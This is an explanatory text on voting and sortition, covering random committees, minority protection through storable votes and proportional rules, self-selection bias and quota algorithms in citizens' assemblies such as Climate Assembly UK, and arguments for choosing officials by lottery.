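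*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* concludes that liquid democracy may be less accurate than both direct and representative democracy. The experiments support the comparison with direct voting, at least when experts are only moderately better than everyone else. The case for relying on experts is stronger when the gap is wider. Mooers and colleagues calculate that if one member of a group of five is right 90% of the time and the others at most 70%, the best pattern of delegation makes a correct decision 14% more likely than a vote by all five.

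Abstention would achieve almost exactly the same gain in that group. It also gives better-informed people more weight, but spreads that weight over everyone who still votes, so no single person's mistake decides the outcome. Members who know nothing about the printer's finances could leave that question blank without having to work out who the experts are. But abstention only works if they recognise their own ignorance. In the experiment with the dots, people's accuracy predicted whether they chose to vote only very weakly, if at all.

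## Should one committee decide every issue, and what happens to minorities?

A committee that sits for a whole year causes no more disagreement on average than a new committee for each issue. But when the same people keep ending up on opposite sides, the year-long committee makes the results much more lopsided. In that case, a random committee of any size can't be both accurate and generous to the smaller side. A minority that disagrees with the majority about everything can be guaranteed a share of the decisions only if the voting rule changes.

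Suppose 600 of the association's thousand members form one bloc and 400 form another, and the blocs disagree on all forty issues of the year. Under direct voting, the larger bloc wins every time. The social cost is 16,000, the lowest possible. Social cost counts losses regardless of who bears them, so it would also be 16,000 if a different set of 400 members lost each issue. A typical member would then lose about 16 times and win about 24 times.

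With a random committee, the smaller bloc sometimes gets lucky.

| Members | Chance that the smaller bloc wins an issue | Average wins in forty issues | Expected cost divided by lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 35% | 14 | 1.18 |
| 11 | 25% | 10 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 15% | 6 | 1.08 |
| 101 | 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| Everyone | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Each win for the smaller bloc disappoints 600 people instead of 400, so it counts as an error by the committee. A larger committee makes fewer of these errors, which means the minority wins less often.

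A similar trade-off arises when a single decision has many options. *$k$-Approval Veto* (2025) studies a family of voting rules with an adjustable setting, $k$ (not a committee size). Raising $k$ protects minorities better, but the strongest protection comes with high distortion.

### One committee for the year, or forty?

If one committee of 25 decides all forty issues in a year, the smaller bloc has a 15% chance of winning every issue and otherwise wins none. If the association draws a new committee for each issue, the smaller bloc wins about six, usually between two and ten, and the chance that it wins none is below one in 500. The expected social cost is the same under both methods, but a bad draw for the standing committee raises the year's social cost from 16,000 to 24,000, while drawing a new committee each time rarely pushes it above 18,000.

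This difference depends on the blocs. If people's opinions on one issue were unrelated to their opinions on the next, a standing committee would behave almost like a new committee drawn for each issue.

The case for a standing committee is mostly practical. Forty committees of 25 cast as many votes as one committee that votes forty times, but 1,000 members have to be prepared instead of 25. Suppose that introducing a new member to the rules and the accounts takes as much effort as casting nine votes. The total effort is then equal to 1,225 votes for the standing committee and 10,000 for the forty committees. By the worst-case formula for the best committee size, the association should then make the fresh committees about a quarter as large as a standing one, which roughly doubles their extra disagreements. Experienced members may also be better at judging facts, such as whether to believe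 the printer's accounts. However, a standing committee is easier to bribe, because its majority of thirteen has to be won over only once, while fresh draws require winning over thirteen new people every time.

A shorter term is a compromise. If the committee changes after every ten issues, the smaller bloc's chance of winning nothing all year falls from 85% to 52%, and its chance of winning everything falls to about one in 2,000.

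### Choosing who sits on which committee

Forty committees of 25 have exactly one seat for each of the thousand members. Thirteen votes control a committee, so the 400 members of the smaller bloc are enough to control thirty committees. An organiser who assigns the seats instead of drawing lots could therefore let that bloc win any number of issues from none to thirty, while still giving every member one seat and one vote.

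Elkind, Pasechnik and Wooldridge, in *Strategic Considerations in the Design of Committees*, study this problem for an organiser who knows everybody's preferences and wants a particular set of outcomes. For yes-or-no issues, they give an efficient method that finds a suitable assignment whenever one exists. It solves a network flow problem in which each member can go to one committee where they agree with the organiser, and each committee needs enough of these members for a majority. The organiser can then fill the remaining seats with anyone. With more than two options per issue, the problem is computationally hard under many voting rules.

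Elkind and colleagues intend their method for harmless purposes, such as helping a university form committees whose decisions fit together. An organiser could also use it to rig the results, which is a good reason to assign the seats by lot.

### Saving votes for the issues that matter most

*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) describes a population of 100 in which 55 people support three proposals and 45 oppose them. The groups care about the proposals to different degrees.

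| Proposal | Value of winning to each supporter | Value of winning to each opponent | Total value if it passes | Total value if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

Majority voting passes all three proposals, as if only the 55 had the right to vote, even though the third does more harm than good. The 45 can't solve this by trading votes, because the 55 already win every vote and have nothing to gain from a trade.

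Storable votes give the 45 a way to win. Casella (2005) proposed the system in *Storable votes* with the European Central Bank in mind. Each member of the bank's council would receive one vote per meeting and could save it for a later meeting. In her simplest case, two people decide two questions, and each should vote on the first only if they care about it more than average. If strength of feeling is spread evenly, this achieves about 84% of the greatest possible gain over random decisions, compared with 75% when votes can't be saved.

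That model had no permanent minority, so Casella and colleagues added one. In their experiments, a group of three and a group of two disagreed on two proposals in a row. Each person had one regular vote per proposal and two bonus votes to use on either, so the majority had twelve votes in all and the minority had eight.

Suppose the members of each group feel equally strongly about a proposal. In one equilibrium, the minority casts six votes on the first proposal if it cares a lot and two if it doesn't, while the majority casts seven if it cares a lot and five if it doesn't. If only the minority cares a lot about the first proposal, it wins that proposal by six to five. If only the majority does, it casts seven votes on the first proposal, and the minority wins the second by six to five. Each of these cases occurs a quarter of the time and gives the minority one of the two proposals, so the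 minority wins a quarter of all proposals.

The student participants came close to this prediction, with minorities winning 22 to 26% of the time. When members of a group differed in how strongly they felt, minorities of two won only about 15% of the time, because they often wanted to spend their votes on different proposals. Compared with majority voting, total benefit rose slightly when group members shared priorities and fell somewhat when they didn't.

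In this two-proposal version, a minority needs at least 40% of the voters to win when each group acts together. A majority that spreads its votes evenly casts two per person on each proposal, while each minority voter can cast at most three on a single proposal. Smaller groups can win when the agenda is longer. If everyone had forty bonus votes for forty issues, a bloc of fifty people could put 2,050 votes on one issue and beat 950 opponents who cast two each.

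Members can save votes only if they will still be there for later issues, so storable votes need a standing committee or a vote by everyone. Storable votes also work only if minority members concentrate them on the same issues. If everybody spreads their bonus votes evenly, the result is ordinary majority voting.

*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey responses to estimate the effect of one bonus vote in real elections. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15 to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. Total welfare rose in 85 to 95% of the cases where it won.

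### Sharing out the decisions

Storable votes help a minority that cares more about some issues than others. Other rules give every group a share of the decisions in proportion to its size, even if all issues matter equally to the group.

*A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) defines a group as deserving $\ell$ decisions if it could still get $\ell$ decisions that all its members want, no matter which reasonable set of decisions the other voters had fixed first. A set is reasonable if it gives the other voters fewer decisions per person than $\ell$ decisions would give the group. If the 400 claim sixteen of the 40 decisions, the 600 can fix at most 23 first, which leaves seventeen, so the claim succeeds. If the 400 claim seventeen, the 600 can fix 25, which leaves only fifteen, so the claim fails.

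In general, a share $s$ of the voters who agree on $p$ issues deserves $sp$ decisions, rounded down. If the 400 agreed on only twenty of the forty issues, they would deserve eight. If the formula is applied to each issue separately, they deserve 0.4 of a decision each time, which rounds down to zero, so they get none across all forty issues. A minority can therefore deserve decisions only if the rule considers many issues together. The minority doesn't have to register as a group, since the guarantee covers any set of voters who agree on enough issues.

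Proportional Approval Voting, described earlier as a way to elect committees, can also make decisions. Each voter's $j$th win adds $1/j$ points to the score. Giving the smaller bloc a sixteenth win adds $400/16=25$ points and removes the $600/25=24$ points from the larger bloc's twenty-fifth win. A seventeenth would add about 23.5 points and remove 25. The score is therefore highest when the smaller bloc gets exactly sixteen wins.

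This rule needs everyone's opinions on all forty issues before it settles any of them. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, show that Sequential Phragmén gives similar guarantees while deciding each issue as it comes up. Each decision adds one unit of load, shared among the people who wanted it. Loads add up across issues, and the rule picks the option that keeps the largest personal load as low as possible. The larger bloc wins the first issue, at a load of $1/600$ per person. A second win would raise its members' loads to $2/600$, which is more than the $1/400$ that members of the smaller bloc would carry if they won, so the smaller bloc wins the second issue. Over every five issues, the larger bloc wins three and the smaller bloc two.

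When decisions are logically linked, giving a group its share of them may be impossible without a contradiction. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) finds that full guarantees are always possible only for restricted kinds of agenda, though approximate guarantees are possible for a much wider range.

A proportional rule also makes a standing committee much less risky. The smaller bloc wins sixteen issues if it has ten members on the committee and eleven if it has seven. The luck of the draw changes the number of wins by a few instead of deciding every issue that year.

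### Fair seats don't guarantee fair decisions

Researchers often judge a committee's fairness by a demanding standard called the core. A committee is in the core if no group of voters could use its share of the seats to choose members whom everyone in the group would prefer to the whole elected committee. Suppose there are two blocs, one of 600 voters and one of 400, and each approves only of its own candidates. The 400 are entitled to ten of the 25 seats. A committee with only nine of their candidates is not in the core, because they could choose ten of their own and all be better off. A committee with fifteen of the larger bloc's candidates and ten of the smaller bloc's is in the core.

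For almost a decade, nobody knew whether every approval election has a core committee. Peters showed in 2025 that Proportional Approval Voting always finds one for up to eight seats, and *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) settled the question for populations with at most seven different ballots. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, then proved that a core committee always exists and gave an efficient way to find one. In their proof, voters pay for the elected members, and they look for a committee whose payments are as balanced as possible.

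If a committee has blocs of fifteen and ten members and decides forty issues by majority, it will reject the smaller bloc's wishes on all forty. A random committee would be better for that bloc, since it would have a 15% chance of a favorable draw. Proportional seats lead to proportional decisions only if the committee also decides proportionally, or lets a randomly chosen member settle each issue.

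### Does fairness survive sampling?

Brustle and colleagues use the budget model described earlier to ask whether a random panel that treats the groups among its own members fairly also makes a decision that is fair to the population. Here, a decision is in the core if no group could take its proportional share of the budget and spend it in a way that all its members would prefer. For example, in a population of 1,000 with €100,000 to spend, a group of 400 could claim €40,000.

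They prove that if the panel's budget is in the core for its members, it is almost in the core for the population with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $m$ projects and a margin of error $\varepsilon$, the panel needs on the order of

$$\frac{m\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

members, however large the population is. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, "almost" means that the 400 would have a valid objection only if they could do better with €35,000, and if each member's dissatisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.05.

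The proof uses a fine grid over all possible budgets. In a large enough panel, the share of people who prefer one budget to another is nearly the same as in the population, for every pair of budgets on the grid at once. If a large group in the population had a serious objection to the panel's budget, a similar share of the panel would have it too, and the budget would not be in the core for the panel's members.

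The margin of error matters most to small groups. With a margin of $\varepsilon=0.05$, a group that makes up less than 5% of the population can never have a valid objection, so the theorem doesn't protect it. To protect a group of 1%, the margin must be below 0.01, which requires more than 25 times as many panel members.

*Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) finds that electing a proportional committee of $k$ members from a sample of ballots also takes a large sample. One basic requirement is that whenever at least $1/k$ of the voters approve of the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves of a committee member. About $k^4$ ballots are enough to meet this and some stronger requirements with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors, and some elections need about $k^3$. For 25 seats, these figures are roughly 390,000 and 16,000.

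So many ballots are needed because a group just large enough to deserve a seat can be hard to distinguish from one that is slightly too small. The relevant thresholds, $1/k$ and $1/(k+1)$, differ by only about $1/k^2$. In a sample of $t$ ballots, the measured size of such a group is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{kt}$, so $t$ must be around $k^3$ to tell the two apart.

If the requirement covers every group above $1/(k+1)$ of the voters, no fixed sample size is enough for all elections. For example, suppose 25 groups have 26 voters each, a twenty-sixth group has 27, and each group has its own candidate for one of 25 seats. Only the group of 27 is large enough to be entitled to a seat, but if the count misses one of its ballots, all 26 groups look identical. If the requirement covers only groups that exceed the threshold by some fixed percentage, about $k^2$ ballots are enough, or a few hundred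 for 25 seats, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Taking turns on a permanent assembly

A group too small for a seat on every panel can still have one from time to time if membership rotates. East Belgium created what Flanigan and Volić call the world's first permanent citizens' council with standing power to set an agenda. Its members rotate, but it can keep its staff and files.

Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, give an example with panels of four and a population split into groups of one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth. The largest group gets two seats on each panel, the next gets one, and the two smallest take turns in the last seat. After two panels, each group has had exactly its share of the eight seats.

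They aim to represent large groups on every panel and smaller groups over time, while giving each person the same chance of serving. Like Fair Greedy Capture, they measure how similar people are by distance, and they guarantee each large enough group a representative who is not too far away. It is possible to do this within a constant factor, for each panel and for all panels taken together.

It is harder to ensure that all the panels held so far, taken together, are also representative at every point. One method keeps both each panel and the combined panels representative, but its bound on distance can grow roughly fourfold with each further panel, so after five panels it may be about a thousand times as large. The bound stops growing if individual panels no longer have to be representative. An assembly that expects to run for decades may therefore have to choose between a strong guarantee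 for each panel and one for all its panels so far.

Taking turns gives a small group a voice, and on a council that sets the agenda, one member can raise a problem nobody else had noticed. But one member out of four will still lose most disputes.

### Is a fair share worth the extra disagreements?

Giving the smaller bloc sixteen of the forty decisions raises the social cost from 16,000 to 19,200, or 20%. A utilitarian can reply that the purpose of majority voting is to leave as few people as possible with a decision they didn't want, not to share out victories, and each decision given to the 400 disappoints 200 more people. A member who didn't know which bloc she would belong to would expect to win 24 issues under majority voting and only 20.8 under proportional sharing. If she cares only about her expected number of wins, she should choose majority voting.

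Storable votes avoid part of this objection because the minority tends to win where it cares more, and total welfare can then rise. But in a very large population, this works only if members of a group care about the same issues at the same time. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman point out that otherwise individual differences cancel out, both groups care equally on average, and the efficiency argument for protecting the minority disappears.

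The utilitarian reply also assumes that a person's fortieth win is worth as much as the first. Somebody who has never won may well value a first win far more than somebody with 39 wins values another, and a utilitarian who accepts this has a reason to let the minority make some of the decisions. If a person's $j$th win is worth $1/j$ as much as the first, total welfare equals the score used by Proportional Approval Voting, and the minority should get sixteen decisions. If the value of winning grows with the square root of the number of wins, the minority should get twelve.

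## Is a random committee still representative when most people decline to serve?

A committee drawn from volunteers represents the people who volunteer, usually only 2 to 5% of those invited. If willingness to serve is correlated with opinion, enlarging the committee reduces random error but not the bias from self-selection. Quotas can correct imbalances in traits that organisers know about, such as age and education, but they can't correct differences of opinion between those who volunteer and those who decline within the same group.

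### From 30,000 letters to 108 members

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually invite a large random sample of residents, put those who accept into a pool, and draw a panel from the pool by lot. The panel has to meet quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members from each group. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK to consider how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Parliament sent 30,000 letters in late 2019, a fifth of them to the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. In all, 1,748 people volunteered. That is 5.8% of the number of letters, but only about 2.9% of the roughly 60,000 people invited, because most households contain more than one eligible person.

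*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates who was most likely to accept an invitation to serve. Education had the strongest effect, and older, urban, male and non-white residents also volunteered more often. The least willing volunteers had an estimated 0.78% chance of accepting, about a quarter of the average.

Opinion made a much bigger difference. Only four volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change, although about one resident in twenty held this view. They were therefore at most about a twentieth as likely to volunteer as the average resident. Their proportional share of the 110 seats was 6.5, so there would have been too few of them even if all four had served. The assembly that met had 108 members, of whom three were not at all concerned. The organisers made up for this by giving extra seats to people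 who were "not very concerned".

### Why a larger panel doesn't help

Suppose 55% of a large population supports a proposal and 45% opposes it. Organisers invite 100,000 people at random, and 2% of the supporters and 4% of the opponents accept. The pool then contains 1,100 supporters and 1,800 opponents, so opponents make up 62% of it. The table compares a panel drawn from this pool with one where everyone invited agrees to serve.

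| Members | Chance of a wrong decision if everyone serves | Chance if only volunteers serve | Expected cost divided by lowest cost, everyone | Expected cost divided by lowest cost, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 62% | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 43% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 11 | 37% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 25 | 31% | 89% | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 101 | 16% | 99% | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | practically 100% | 1.00 | 1.22 |

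The earlier guarantees for random committees still apply, but they cover only how closely the panel resembles the pool of people willing to serve, and 62% of that pool is opposed, while most voters are in favor. Sending more letters makes the pool larger but doesn't change that percentage.

If people on the minority side accept twice as often as those on the majority side, any minority of more than a third outnumbers the majority among the volunteers. In the association, 334 dissenters would supply as many volunteers as 668 other members, so a very large panel would side with them against the other 666, at almost twice the lowest possible social cost. That is about as bad as the worst case when a single random voter decides and nobody can decline.

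A much smaller difference in acceptance rates is enough to reverse the result when opinion is closely divided. As calculated earlier, 1,001 randomly chosen participants would have reversed the 2016 British referendum about 12% of the time. If people who wanted to remain had been 20% more likely to accept, the figure would have been about 95%.

Organisers could undo the bias if they knew how likely each volunteer had been to accept. In the example, they would give each opponent in the pool half a supporter's chance of a seat, and the expected split would return to 55–45. Flanigan and colleagues prove that such a correction can give everyone in the population nearly the same chance of reaching the panel while keeping its composition close to proportional, if organisers send enough letters. The likelihood of accepting is hard to estimate because nobody records the traits of people who ignore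 the letter, so Flanigan and colleagues compare the pool with a general population survey. But their estimates depend only on recorded traits. If opponents of a proposal are keener to serve than supporters of the same age and education, the estimates won't reflect it.

### What quotas can and can't repair

Quotas have the same limitation. Suppose half the population is young and half is old, and 70% of the young and 40% of the old support the proposal, which again makes 55% overall. The quotas require the panel to be half young and half old.

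| Who accepts twice as often | Support in the population | Support among volunteers | Support on the panel, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old people, whatever their opinion | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Opponents, whatever their age | 55% | 38% | 39% |

In the first case, the bias comes entirely from age, so the quota removes all of it. In the second, the panel has the right numbers of young and old people, but too many in each group are opponents.

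The obvious remedy is a quota on opinion, and Climate Assembly UK used one for concern about climate change. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether quotas on other traits could also make panels representative in climate concern. The study drew panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents and compared each panel's climate concern with that of all the respondents. Without quotas, an average of about 3.8 of the 40 seats would have had to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match. Quotas on seven demographic traits left this figure at 3.8, and adding political party reduced it only to 3.6, although party and climate concern are correlated. A direct quota on concern reduced it to 1.4.

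The respondents also thought opinions mattered more than demographics. Kalayci and colleagues showed them pairs of invented candidates and asked which would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party had by far the largest effect. For a climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when the profiles left out party and second most, after party, when they included it. Demographics still mattered, especially to young respondents. For the general assembly, those under 30 were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from another age group. Choices between invented candidates can't show how people would judge a whole panel, but they fit Meir and colleagues' assumption that voters care more about decisions than about who makes them.

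Opinion quotas have two drawbacks. Organisers have to know the question in advance, so a standing committee can't have quotas for issues that nobody has thought of yet. Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie about their opinions. The average volunteer for Climate Assembly UK had about a 6% chance of a seat, but three of the four volunteers who said they were unconcerned about climate change got one, so a committed climate campaigner who claimed to be unconcerned would have had a far better chance.

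### Raising the lowest chance first

Any quota that corrects an unrepresentative pool of volunteers must give people from groups that rarely volunteer a better chance of a seat than other volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, leximin, that keeps this inequality as small as the quotas allow. Leximin considers every lottery over the panels that meet the quotas and finds those in which the lowest chance of a seat for any volunteer is as high as possible. Among these, it raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, then the third-lowest, and so on.

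In one example, five people volunteer for a panel with three seats. The panel must have two young members and one old one, and must include both sexes. Five possible panels meet these requirements.

| Volunteer | Older method | Leximin | All five panels equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, young | 7/12 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Bob, old | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Ciara, young | 7/12 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Dan, young | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
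| Ella, old | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

Exactly one old person serves, so Bob's and Ella's chances add up to 1, and the lower of the two can't exceed 1/2. Leximin therefore gives them 1/2 each. This would still allow a lottery in which Dan has a chance of 1/2 and Alice and Ciara have 3/4 each. But leximin next raises the lowest remaining chance as far as possible, which gives all three young volunteers 2/3.

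A real pool allows too many possible panels to list. The program starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until no such panel exists. On ten real pools from Europe and North America, this took between one second and 67 minutes. Four of the ten appear below.

| Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance for all | Lowest chance, older method | Lowest chance, leximin |
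|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |

The older method fills one seat at a time while trying to keep the quotas achievable. In nine of the ten pools, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected, mainly those with several over-represented traits. Leximin raised the lowest chance to between 26% and 65% of what each volunteer would have if all chances were equal. In a typical pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the older method than anyone had under leximin.

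Leximin equalises chances only among volunteers, so it does not help residents who would never volunteer. It also does not balance combinations of traits. A panel can have the right number of women and of young people but hardly any young women. In one pool that Flanigan and colleagues examined, both methods left some groups defined by two traits more than 15 percentage points from their proportional share.

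### Making every qualifying panel equally likely

Different lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance of selection while grouping volunteers differently. Leximin doesn't control these groupings, and its lottery usually contains only a few panels, so two volunteers may always serve together or never do.

In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance, which is the most random lottery possible (technically, the one with maximum entropy). Drawing people at random and redrawing until a panel meets every quota would achieve this but take far too long, so their program gets the same result by counting panels. It worked for 78 of 86 real pools and failed only where there were unusually many quotas.

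The last column of the five-person table shows that this method is less fair than leximin. Dan sits on four of the five panels and Ella on only two, so the lowest chance is 2/5, between the older method's 1/3 and leximin's 1/2. On real pools, its fairness was also between the two. But its panels tended to contain a wider mix of trait combinations. When de Azevedo and Gölz left out the quotas for one trait, such as age, their panels were also more likely than leximin's to meet those quotas by luck. That is useful to an association that can't predict which traits will matter. A second version of the program lets organisers set each volunteer's chance, for instance at leximin's values, and then makes the lottery as random as those chances allow.

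Organisers have been quick to use this research. According to Flanigan and Volić, organisers selected the members of 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025 with Panelot, a free website that hosts many of these methods.

### When members drop out

A panel that meets every quota when it is selected may no longer do so on its first day if some members drop out. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, collected data on 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, and people with insecure housing or little education dropped out more often than others. Young people and less educated people had also been less willing to volunteer for Climate Assembly UK.

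Organisers have to choose alternates before they know who will be missing. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who best restore the quotas on average. Combinations of traits matter because, if a young man without a degree is likely to leave, one alternate like him can restore the quotas for age, gender and education. In tests on real data, their method produced more representative panels than common practice, with fewer alternates.

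Its estimates could be wrong, though, and it assumes that members drop out independently, which fails when a snowstorm or a train strike keeps many away at once. It can also pick some people with certainty, which defeats the purpose of a lottery. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) addresses all three problems by choosing a panel that can withstand dropouts without alternates. Organisers set how far off the estimates might be, and the method guards against the worst pattern of dropouts within that range, while keeping everyone's chance of a seat between two chosen limits. Tighter limits made the final panel less representative, at a roughly constant rate. Allowing for too much error in the estimates tended to do more harm than allowing for too little.

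Climate Assembly UK took simpler precautions. It kept a reserve list and set aside five of its 110 seats for groups that were very small or likely to lose members. It also paid members £150 per weekend and covered travel and childcare. Even at the worst-attended weekend, 103 of the 108 members were present.

### When equal chances and representation conflict

Even if nobody declined or dropped out, giving everyone an equal chance of selection might not produce a representative panel. In *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?*, Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues again treat the difference between two people as a distance. A person's dissatisfaction with a panel is the distance to their $q$-th closest member. People are content with one member like them when $q=1$, but want a majority like them when $q=13$ on a panel of 25.

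If $q$ is more than half the panel size $k$, a uniform draw has an expected total dissatisfaction of at most

$$\frac{2k}{k-q+1}$$

times the lowest possible. For $k=25$ and $q=13$, this is about 3.8. If $q$ is at most half of $k$, there is no such guarantee for any method that gives everyone an equal chance.

Suppose 976 of the association's 1,000 members agree on everything, while each of the other 24 has views that nobody shares. If everyone wants just one like-minded person on a panel of 25, the only panel that satisfies them all consists of the 24 loners and one of the 976. Each loner is then certain of a seat, but each of the 976 has only about one chance in a thousand. Giving everybody an equal chance, one in forty, would leave most of the loners off nearly every panel. Their dissatisfaction would be infinitely many times the minimum, which is zero because the first panel satisfies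 everyone.

The perfect panel would give every view a hearing, but it would be badly suited to majority decisions, since 976 people would have one vote out of 25. Equal chances of selection therefore suit a committee that votes, while a body that only collects ideas has more reason to depart from them. Ebadian and colleagues also offer a compromise that starts with the best panel and swaps in $q$ randomly chosen people. In a population of $n$, this gives everyone at least a $q/n$ chance of a seat and raises total dissatisfaction to at most $q+1$ times the minimum.

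The conflict was milder in tests on American and British survey data. A uniform draw produced at most about twice as much dissatisfaction as a nearly optimal panel, except in the American data when people wanted almost every member to be like them.

### Do panels reach the public's conclusions?

A referendum on a panel's recommendation is the most direct test of whether the panel represents voters. In the best-known example, Ireland's 2018 vote on abortion, about two thirds of voters agreed with the assembly. But Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* points out that public opinion had already shifted before the assembly met. The test was also easy, because a random committee of 25 sides with a two-thirds majority about 96% of the time, and self-selection could overturn such a majority only if opponents were more than twice as likely as supporters to accept a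 seat. The result is therefore some evidence against large biases, but it reveals little about the smaller ones that would decide a close vote.

Members may also become less like the people they represent once they start work. Involve, the charity that ran Climate Assembly UK's meetings, found that members came to feel they had more say over Parliament and that the political system worked better. Both changes had almost disappeared some time after the assembly ended. This suggests that they came from taking part, an experience the rest of the public didn't share.

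How organisers run the discussion can influence members too. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a briefing from a British research centre, observes that climate assemblies often highlight affordability, personal freedom and convenience. People in other settings are just as keen to talk about fairness, responsibility and trust. The briefing also criticises assemblies for treating climate change as a technical problem for experts to solve.

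Suppose a perfectly representative panel starts out 55% in favor of a proposal, and the discussion changes the minds of one supporter in five. Support falls to 44%, and a large panel will almost certainly reject what most of the public still wants. As with the journal's business plan, whether this is a mistake depends on whether the standard is people's current preferences or their informed ones. Organisers could learn more about what caused the shift by running two panels on the same question with different speakers and facilitators. If both panels moved in the same direction, the particular speakers and facilitators would be less likely to be the cause, although both panels would still consist of volunteers.

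## Why let only some people vote, and is it fair to the rest?

A vote on a small committee is much more likely to decide the outcome than a vote in a referendum, so committee members have more reason to study the question, and others have more reason to buy their votes. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, but people who aren't selected have no vote and, unlike voters in an election, can't remove the members.

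### When is it worth studying the question?

The case for letting a few people decide rests on four premises.

1. People spend time on a decision only if their effort is likely to make a difference.
2. In a mass vote, one ballot almost never decides the outcome.
3. On a small committee, one vote often does.
4. A random committee starts out with roughly the same mix of wishes as the population.

If all four are true, the committee will decide much as the population would if everyone had studied the question.

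Suppose a voter would give 1,000 hours of her time to get the outcome that is better for her, and studying raises her chance of recognising it from 60% to 80%. If her vote alone decided the outcome, studying would be worth up to 200 hours. Otherwise, it is worth 200 hours multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the outcome.

| How the others vote | Chance of deciding among 101 voters | Study worth doing | Chance of deciding among a million | Study worth doing |
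|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to vote yes or no | 8% | 16 hours | 0.08% | 10 minutes |
| Each votes yes with a chance of 51% | 8% | 16 hours | practically zero | none |
| Every split is equally likely | 1% | 2 hours | one in a million | under a second |

If 101 committee members each study for 16 hours, they spend about 1,600 hours in total. A million voters who each spent ten minutes would spend about 167,000 hours, and hardly any of them would learn much.

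The first premise is the weakest, because it describes people who think only of themselves. On a question of fact that matters equally to everyone, a one-in-a-million chance of helping a million people is worth as much as helping one person for certain. Someone who cares about everyone affected should study for up to 200 hours, even in the case shown in the last row of the table. This argument is weaker for questions of preference, where mistakes in very close votes do little harm.

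*Government by Jury*, a 1984 draft by Bergstrom and Varian, puts the argument into a mathematical model. Equality by Lot's *Bergstrom and Varian* (2011), a post on a blog about choosing officials by lottery, objects that everyone in the model has identical interests. Each person would then happily leave the decision to anyone who had studied the issue, but people don't feel that way about issues such as taxes.

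Taken alone, the argument would favor a committee of one, since a single member's vote always decides the outcome. In *Democracy Counts*, Estlund (2012) finds nothing unfair about having a single legislator if that person is chosen by lottery. He thinks the plausible reasons for having more legislators concern the quality of the discussion or the decision. He also doubts that shrinking an assembly of ordinary size would make its members try much harder, because one member's vote rarely decides anything in such an assembly and a well-informed speaker can sway others in a large assembly as well as in a small one.

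### What would the lottery replace?

In 1972, the economists Mueller, Tollison and Willett proposed drawing a national legislature at random from the voters. According to the extract in Equality by Lot's *Mueller, Tollison and Willett advocating sortition in 1972* (2023), they expected that members would have no district to reward with public money and that minorities would hold seats in proportion to their numbers. They admitted that voters would lose the power to punish legislators in elections. Citizens would be equal "ex ante rather than ex post", meaning before the draw but not after it.

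Later writers have proposed lotteries for different purposes. Amar (1984) would let everyone vote for a district representative and then draw one ballot to pick the winner, so a candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning. López-Guerra (2021), in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, defends his earlier proposal to choose the voters themselves by lottery. Guerrero argued in *Against Elections* (2014) for choosing political officials by lottery, a system he calls lottocracy. *How to open representative democracy to the future* describes Landemore's "open democracy", which also replaces elected officials with randomly selected ones but adds widespread public participation in lawmaking. Gastil and Wright, in *Legislature by Lot*, propose choosing only one chamber by lot.

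| Proposal | What the lottery selects | What it replaces | What voters can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
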